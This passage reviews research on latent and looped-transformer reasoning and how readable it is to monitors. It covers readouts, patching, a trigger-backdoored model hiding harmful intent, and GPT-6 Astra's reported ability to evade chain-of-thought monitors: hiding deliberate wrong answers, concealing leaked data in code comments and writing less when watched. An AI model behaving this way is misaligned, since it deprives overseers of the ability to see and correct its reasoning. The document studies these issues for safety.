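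On problems of this length, the intermediate value (13) was readable at all six vectors. Liang and Pan then ran the model with a wrong second input and patched in activations from the correct run. Patching at the opening marker restored full accuracy after the second layer, and patching the first latent step restored about 80%. Patching the later steps restored nothing, although the 13 was readable there too. Attention heads carried the last input (7) straight from the prompt to the position of the answer, without relying on the vectors, and the model combined it with the 13 there.

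On problems with three steps, the model formed both intermediate values. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, and this was still true with 31 steps. Liang and Pan also allowed the model up to 20 vectors, but it did not use them to build a longer chain.

Their explanation is that a model can do well on the task without using most of a long history, because many inputs merge different running values into one. If an input is 10, for example, a running value of 7 becomes 71, or 21 after subtracting 50, and a running value of 12 becomes 121, or 21 after subtracting 100. Later results no longer depend on which of the two values came before. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge values in this way, so on average less than one step follows the last merger.

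If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no step merges different values, so the answer depends on every input. With such moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and the late intermediate values disappeared from the readouts. Liang and Pan saw the same difference when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables, some of which merged values and some of which didn't. The shortcut works when the early steps hardly affect the answer, but these models did not carry out the full chain of steps when it was needed.

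This also happens, to a lesser degree, with school maths problems. When CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues found the expected intermediate results in the readouts for 97.1% of problems with one intermediate result and 75.0% of problems with three.

### The breadth-first-search claim

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they built from statements about invented categories, such as "every lempus is a rorpus". The model has to work out which category someone named Alex belongs to by following a chain of statements, and many chains are dead ends. Coconut solved 97.0% of the puzzles, compared with 77.5% for a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning steps.

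To see how the model reasoned in vectors, Hao and colleagues interrupted it after one or two vectors and made it write the next step. In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories. After one vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different category, "grimpus", so it had evidently not committed to the category it first ranked highest. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all the branches at one depth before going deeper, whereas a written chain of thought has to pick one branch at a time.

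Their own results already gave reason for doubt. They had trained a control model through the same stages, with a learned "pause" token in place of each fed-back vector, and it solved 96.6% of the puzzles. A model trained through the same stages with no extra positions solved 95.5%.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal computation of this control, the pause-token model. The model has extra positions where it can compute, but nothing passes from its last layer back to its first. It still showed the supposed signs of search. As in Coconut, the probability of categories on the right path rose from the first position to the second, and the spread over alternatives narrowed. Another control kept the fed-back vectors but mixed examples from different stages during training, and the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to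 depend more on the training schedule than on the feedback. This makes some sense, because each stage trains the model to write the next step after a given number of vectors.

The arithmetic readouts had the same problem. The pause-token model's positions matched a correct intermediate result more often than CODI's did. Even a GPT-2 trained only to write out its steps showed some alternation between readable and unreadable positions.

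The result of a readout also depends on the method used. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different runs in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. When they scored the two answers under a fixed template, the model seemed to have chosen early. When they used different instructions to read the same vectors, both answers appeared to remain possible until the last step. Whether one concludes that the vectors hold several possibilities at once apparently depends on which readout one trusts.

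### Taking the vectors away

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the models need their vectors, by removing them and asking for the answer:

| Model (GPT-2) | Logic puzzles | Without vectors | Arithmetic | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

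(For the pause-token model, the researchers removed the tokens.)

Coconut solves the logic puzzles as well without its vectors as with them. It may still do some kind of search when the vectors are present, but that search can't explain its high score. Two further results are evidence against a search. Patching the vectors from a correct run into a run on another puzzle did nothing to restore the original answer, while patching the prompt restored it. Each vector was also so similar to the one before it that copying the previous vector predicted it about as well as any fitted rule.

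These results weaken readouts as evidence, but not causal tests. A readout supports a claimed mechanism only if it would look different in a model without that mechanism. The pause-token model can't search by feeding vectors back, yet it gives the same readout. Patching tests whether changing a vector changes this model's answer. If putting in the vector for 12 moves the answer from 24 to 20, the vector affects the sum, whatever happens in a control model. Patching does not show that the feedback was necessary to produce the number, because a pause-token position might store an 8 just as usefully. Showing that requires both patching and a comparison with the control model.

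Causal tests have problems too. Without its vectors, Coconut scores 7.7%, less than half the 16.5% that GPT-2 scores when trained to answer directly, so the vectors can't be responsible for the whole drop. By the end of its training, Coconut is being trained to answer only after six vectors, and removing them puts it in an unfamiliar situation. The mixed-stage model, which continued to train on the earlier stages, improved when its vectors were removed. It probably went back to writing out its steps, since its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained to do so.

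Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by training each model to answer with no intermediate steps, with written steps, or with vectors, as in the Llama experiment. On two sets of logic puzzles, the vectors changed scores by at most 0.4 points. On GSM8k, they added 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2, but for the other three combinations of method and base model, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.9. So a model can come to depend heavily on its vectors for arithmetic even though similar training would have let it do about as well without them.

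Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cut the latent phase short in models trained only to use vectors. On the logic puzzles, these models almost never needed any of their six vectors to reach the same answer they gave with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it. On arithmetic, all the latent reasoning models needed at least some of their vectors.

Removing one vector at a time gives a more detailed picture. Li and colleagues set each of the six to zero in turn and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8k it changed in roughly 10% to 20% of cases for several of the models, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA it mostly changed in fewer than 10%. The middle steps were often the most sensitive, and larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, were less sensitive overall. Li and colleagues also measured how a change at one step affected the output at later steps.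 In models that write their reasoning, most of the influence passed from each step to the next. In latent reasoners it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early vector directly to the last. (As with any ablation to zero, some of these effects may be plain disruption. Matched and mismatched replacements, as in the Llama experiment, would settle this.)

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic but reports fairly similar numbers. The researchers tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they describe the early vectors as critical causal hubs. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first reduced this to 8.7%. The first vector was therefore somewhat useful, but about nine in ten answers did not depend on any of the vectors. Small edits to an early vector changed 21.5% to 24.1%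 of answers, but the researchers had computed those edits to push the model towards a chosen answer. This shows that someone could steer the model through its vectors, but the model need not rely on them as much when no one edits them.

Aswal and colleagues found the same gap on the logic puzzles. They looked for the few directions in each vector to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Deleting those directions did no harm, but amplifying them strongly changed Coconut's answers much more than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a model's use of its vectors is a matter of degree. That conclusion is fair, although amplifying directions by a factor of 50 or 100 takes a model far from its normal behavior.

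### Reading back a whole solution

Recovering a latent reasoner's argument is more useful for monitoring it than recovering single numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover the argument for arithmetic, the only task where their models needed the vectors. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct solution for the total time is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's top ten tokens, 30 appeared at one vector, 40 at a later one and 70 after that.

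They wrote a program that searches for a complete correct solution in this way. It works backwards from the answer, checking that each step's numbers appear before its result. It found a valid solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. To test whether ten tokens per vector were enough for solutions to appear by chance, they also searched for solutions to other problems. Even the best of five such attempts succeeded only 2% to 8% of the time.

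The high figures depend on letting the program take numbers from the question. Without that, the figures for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%. These models store results such as 30 and 40 but not the 10 and the 3 that produced them, and they rarely store the multiplication sign, so a reader has to work out how the results connect.

A monitor wouldn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method builds candidate steps from the readouts and tests each one by editing the question. If a vector shows 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, changing 3 crosswords to 4 in the question should make it show 40. The method makes three such edits for every step. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a solution whose steps each passed at least one edit for 93% of correct answers, and one whose steps each passed all three for 67%. It found solutions far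 less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points, so failing to find one is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

This test is stronger than a plain readout because it requires predicting how the readout will change. But the test edits the question, and a pause-token model might pass it too. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they have not shown that the models use the recovered solutions.

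### Looking for bad intentions

People worry that latent reasoning could hide harmful intentions. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a Coconut model based on GPT-2 to reason about harmful actions without writing anything down. The training data came from 12,000 stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning written by GPT-4o. Two trigger tokens, T and O, controlled the model's behaviour. T alone was paired with immoral reasoning and a harmless action, T and O together with immoral reasoning and a harmful action, and O alone had no effect. After staged training replaced the written reasoning with vectors, the model chose moral actions 91.7% of the time with T alone, about as often as with no trigger (94.2%), but only 12.4% of the time with both triggers.

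In practice, then, a hidden bad state is one that turns into bad behaviour as soon as O appears. Ramjee trained a linear probe to tell runs with both triggers from runs with O alone, where the outputs differ. He then tested it on telling runs with T alone from runs with no trigger, where the outputs look the same. The probe was right 89.4% of the time on the first vector, but its accuracy fell steadily to 58.3% on the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the harmful action early and then suppresses it, and that monitors should therefore watch the early vectors.

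The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the probe merely detects traces of the token T. In both comparisons, one group of runs has T in the prompt and the other doesn't, so such a probe would transfer just as well. The traces might also fade over six steps. A useful control would be a token that appears in the prompt but has no connection with immoral reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the harmful actions come from the vectors. The model can attend to T in the prompt while it writes its answer, just as Liang and Pan's model fetched its last input without going through the vectors. One could test this by patching the vectors from a run with both triggers into a run with O alone. If the model then chose the harmful action, the vectors would be carrying the intention; otherwise, the probe would have been monitoring something the model hardly uses.

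### Vectors that may be unusually close to words

The main limitation of this work is that the models are small and learned their latent reasoning from written reasoning. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, or a Llama model with about a billion. Coconut's vectors replace written steps one or two at a time, and CODI's student model is trained to match a teacher model that has just processed the written steps. Because of this training, the results are likely to resemble written steps.

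There is direct evidence that the text shapes the vectors. Liang and Pan found that the late intermediate values stayed readable when they removed only the loss term that links CODI's teacher and student, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's practice at writing solutions. The architecture also helps make the vectors readable as tokens. Each fed-back vector comes from the final layer, where an ordinary model would be about to pick a token. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a final vector that strongly favours "8" points roughly towards the embedding of "8". The logit lens works best under these conditions.

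Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the kind of intermediate results they could decode from CODI, such as "20, 7, 27". It solved 34.0% of the GSM8k problems, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators. CODI solved 43.7%, which suggests that its vectors or its training contribute something beyond those intermediate results.

*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* treats a model's successive reasoning vectors as a path through space, and reports that CODI's vectors settle towards a stable state while Coconut's spread out unstably. A monitor built for one method might not work on the other, let alone on looped models, which repeat their own layers instead of feeding back a final vector.

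Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be a product of training on correct written solutions, and that the same tools could fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining. The tools could also fail after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers whatever the vectors look like. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), an early attempt to study this, trains a chess-playing language model with a staged latent curriculum and then reinforcement learning. It argues that the model's weights matter more than its latent scratchpad. Because that model also began with a curriculum, the study can't show what vectors would look like in a model that never learned from written steps.

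## Models that repeat their layers before writing a word

Coconut and CODI gain serial computation by adding positions. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, instead reruns some of its layers at the same position. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that this adds computation along the model's depth without lengthening the sequence.

### Eight layers that work like 132

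Many looped language models have three parts. The prelude turns tokens into vectors, the recurrent block runs several times, and the coda turns the result into a prediction. If these parts have $p$, $k$ and $l$ layers and the block runs $d$ times, then, as *LoopCD* (2026) sets out,

$$\text{layers stored}=p+k+l,\qquad \text{layers run}=p+kd+l .$$

Huginn, an open model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has two prelude layers, four recurrent layers and two coda layers. With one loop, it runs 8 layers. With 32 loops, it runs 2 + 128 + 2 = 132 layers using the same weights. The number of layers run sets an upper limit on how many operations can follow one another, but it doesn't measure how many steps of a problem the model completes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that one loop updates every position at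 once and need not match one step of the task.

After the loops, the model writes a token, and the next position starts from that token's embedding. The new position can attend to earlier ones, but its early layers normally have access only to what the same layers produced there on the same loop. Results from later in the computation must therefore become text before those early layers can use them. Coconut avoids this by using the final vector from one step as the input to the next.

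According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each loop requires a full pass through the block, and standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for every layer on every loop. Running the block 32 times therefore takes 32 times as much memory for keys and values as running it once.

### States that settle, orbit or drift

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. They drew the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with different numbers. If $x$ is the text, $P$ the prelude, $R$ the recurrent block and $C$ the coda, the model computes

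$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad \text{prediction}=C(s_r),$$

where $s_0$ is random noise and $r$ is the number of loops.

The block receives $e$ on every loop, and a one-number example shows why. Let $s_i=\rho s_{i-1}+e$, with $\rho=0.5$ and $e=1$. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Starting from 10, it goes to 6, 4 and 3. Both sequences approach 2, so the effect of the random start fades. If the model added $e$ only at the beginning, the state would shrink to zero and lose the input. If $\rho$ were 1, the state would grow by 1 on every loop.

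Geiping and colleagues studied how Huginn's states change by comparing each one with the state after 128 loops. Many settled quickly. Others moved in orbits, such as the state at "3" in a maths question about a 3-egg omelette. A few drifted steadily in one direction, including the state at "wrong" in another prompt. The same patterns appeared from different random starts. Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could serve the same purpose as the circles in networks that do arithmetic, and that a drifting state could count loops. They based both ideas on a few projected paths and did not test either by changing the states.

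Orbits are also rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 school maths problems. Three settled quickly (Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops), while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. A settled model still changes its state from layer to layer, but the state after any given layer is the same on every loop, so the block repeats a fixed cycle. Blayney and colleagues proved that attention patterns must then settle too, and they measured this in the models.

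They also tested stability directly in small versions of Parcae, replacing the part that carries the state from one loop to the next with a single number, like $\rho$ above. They trained these models on at most 16 loops and ran them for up to 128. The predictions stayed steady with $\rho$ at 0.25 but got worse beyond 16 loops with $\rho$ at 1.

Within each loop, the layers mostly repeat the sequence of stages found in an ordinary model of similar design, from mixing information between tokens to refining the next word. Ouro has no coda, so its last layers have to prepare a word at the end of every loop. The first layers of the next loop then partly undo this, and the accuracy of a logit lens falls before it rises again. In Huginn, probes for the answers to science questions improved for about ten loops and then levelled off, though the later loops may do something these probes don't detect.

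### Reading Huginn loop by loop

A model whose state settles could be refining one guess or working through a problem in steps. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for steps in how Huginn solved arithmetic problems with three single-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1. They prompted it to answer immediately and ran it with 16 loops. If it reasoned in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in the readouts before the answer, 7.

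The readouts depended heavily on the layer and the method. After the last layer of the block, a logit lens gave tokens such as "friendships" and "impulse", but running the same state through the coda before decoding it gave digits. After the block's first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

The design explains part of this, because Huginn learned to stop after varying numbers of loops. Passing the last layer's state through the coda is therefore close to what the model does whenever it stops. The result is a draft answer, which is easier to trust than an ordinary logit lens reading but harder to interpret as a step in the computation. If the model would answer "6" after three loops, the 6 may be the result of the multiplication or just a wrong guess at the final answer.

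For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose results were single digits. They used the layers that gave the most sensible readouts. The intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. Their order reversed around the sixth loop in most examples. This might mean the model was rechecking its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not pursue this possibility.

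More loops also made little difference to what Huginn could do without writing. On GSM8k, it solved 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. So loops did not replace written reasoning in this model. It is less certain that Huginn has no hidden steps, because Lu and colleagues used only readouts. They suggest activation patching as a next step. Huginn also got only 19% of the full set of sums right, so it may be a poor model in which to look for a reliable method.

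### A looped model that does take steps

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a task where every step has a known answer. The prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, and the model must name the node where a walk of a given length ends. From node 3, a walk of four hops might go through 11, 6 and 2 and end at 9. The training loss never covered the intermediate nodes.

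They compared a block of four layers run eight times with an ordinary model of 32 layers. Both run 32 layers, but the looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one 25.7 million. At the learning rate chosen for the looped model, it solved the task in all five training runs and the ordinary model in none. At a lower rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five. The advantage of looping was therefore partly that it worked over a wider range of training settings. (The looped models also had a few other differences, such as a learned marker for each loop, so repetition may not deserve all the credit.)

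Sesodia and colleagues then trained probes to read each node of the walk from the position just before the answer, and subtracted the score of probes trained on shuffled labels. In the looped model, the nodes of a four-hop walk became readable one after another, a few layers apart, with the last readable by layer 16. The researchers call this pattern a staircase. In models with a different number of loops, the nodes became readable at a different rate. In the ordinary model that had learned the task, no node beyond the start was readable for 25 layers, and then all four became readable between layers 26 and 30.

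They also patched in states from a prompt with the same ring but a different starting node, then ran the remaining loops. The patch changed the answer as expected if the model uses the staircase. This is a good test because the original starting node is still in the prompt, so the patch might not have affected a model that looked up that node again on each loop.

Looping can therefore produce step-by-step computation when that helps with the task. Such computation may help much less with language modelling on ordinary text, and Huginn shows no sign of the same regular progress when it does arithmetic.

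### Circuits that run more than once

An ordinary circuit diagram needs one node for each attention head. In a looped model, each head runs again on every loop with a different input, so the diagram needs a node for each head on each loop. The model with four layers and eight loops has 32 heads, so its diagram needs 256 nodes. Within one loop, there are 384 possible connections from a head to a head in a later layer. Across all eight loops, where heads can also feed any head in a later loop, there are 31,744.

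One head can also do different jobs on different passes. Copying a repeated pattern normally takes two layers, but one layer run twice would be enough. On the first pass, a previous-token head adds "preceded by A" to the vector at B. On the second pass, an induction head in the same layer finds this label. The induction head would look useless on the first pass. The previous-token head also runs again on the second pass. By then the vector it copies from contains information about two tokens, so it can bring information from two positions back.

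Removing a head on every pass would show that it matters but not on which pass, so an experimenter has to ablate or patch it on each pass separately. Interventions may also cause more general damage in looped models than in others. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that a fully looped model was more sensitive to the order of its layers than a model that had gained layers during training.

Repetition makes some of the analysis easier. Researchers need to calculate the QK and OV circuits only once, because the circuits come from the weights, which are the same on every pass. If a model settles, one description of a head may also cover all its later passes.

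Replacement models such as transcoders must be accurate on every pass, and settling makes this harder to check. If a model settles after 10 of 32 loops, about two thirds of the transcoder's training data are near-copies of earlier states. The transcoder could then be accurate on average but inaccurate on the first ten loops, where most of the change happens. It might also memorise the settled states, as Olah's toy transcoder memorised a repeated list.

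Errors also pass from one loop to the next. In the one-number model, an error of 0.05 added on each loop levels off at 0.1 if $\rho$ is 0.5, but reaches 1.6 after 32 loops if $\rho$ is 1. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature from an early loop could also write the final answer directly, which would hide the staircase.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra's design

Looped models became a public controversy with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, *The Information* had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim describes the source as an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development.

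Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his reply and treats the size of the step towards opaque reasoning as the main question. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. The number of loops and the layout of the layers are not public.

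Pachocki's limit allows some looping. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the number). A model with 10 prelude layers, a block of 40 layers run four times and 10 coda layers would store only 60 layers but run 180, which is within a factor of two of GPT-4's 100. Huginn at 32 loops runs more than 16 times as many layers as it stores. If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra's increase in depth over GPT-4 is far smaller than that.

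The number of layers per token may understate the longest hidden chain of computation. Huginn can save memory by sharing stored keys and values between loops. Depending on how a model does this, an early loop at one position might read what a late loop wrote at the previous position. Results could then pass from late layers to early ones without becoming text, and the hidden chain could grow with the length of the response. No public evidence shows that Astra does this, but Pachocki's short statement doesn't rule it out. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a better measure, the length of the longest chain of computation between points tied to natural language.

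### The objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

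Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and using more of it. This objection holds even if Pachocki's figure is right, since a developer can add loops without storing more layers.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka is less concerned. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats Astra's design as rumour. In another piece, Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" that does not necessarily obscure a model's reasoning. That is fair for a model with few loops, because a 32-layer block run twice has the same depth as an ordinary 64-layer model, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about future models.

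### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published the evidence that Astra is harder to monitor, which makes it much firmer than the evidence about Astra's design. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using tests from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In these tests, a second model reads Astra's chain of thought to detect, for example, whether a hint influenced the answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding task.

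Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It tended to write shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed in several tests when Astra wrote more, but it remained in others. In one of those, someone's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its written reasoning gave grounds that sounded independent of that opinion.

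A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra hid them in conspicuous code comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

Other tests measured what Astra could do without writing, or how well it could control what it wrote. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two of them:

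| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed rules about how to write its reasoning (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such rules in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems with no written steps (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the reasoning alone, when told to hide them | nearly 100% | under 11% |

(A time horizon is the length of problem, usually in human working time, that a model solves half the time. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.)

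In one example, OpenAI asked models who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered correctly. A question like this needs only recall, so the written text did not produce the answer.

Astra could not hide longer reasoning in this way. OpenAI gave it maths problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during a coding job. It solved some, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. This supports the argument that a hard enough task still forces a model to write. OpenAI also stresses that most of the evasion happened when Astra was instructed to do it, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in its alignment tests. But in one test, learning that a monitor was reading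 was enough to make Astra write much less.

### Whether looping is to blame

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He attributed this to models increasingly mixing reasoning with communication and tool use, some of which developers have to supervise, to their growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning, and to better pretraining, which has made them more capable without written steps.

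Looping is not one of these causes. *Astra is hard to monitor* likewise treats the loss of monitorability as alarming, but it suggests that some people read too much into the recurrent design.

But OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only Astra's control over its written reasoning, not its ability to solve problems without writing any. Extra loops would most plausibly help with the second ability, in which AISI found a nearly ninefold increase. OpenAI also reports that the two abilities rose together. Better pretraining may explain the whole increase, as Pachocki's account suggests, or looping may have contributed. If Astra does use loops, OpenAI could test their contribution by running it with fewer and measuring how far the 30.9 minutes falls. The result would need careful interpretation, because a model trained only with a fixed number of loops might fail with fewer for unrelated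 reasons.
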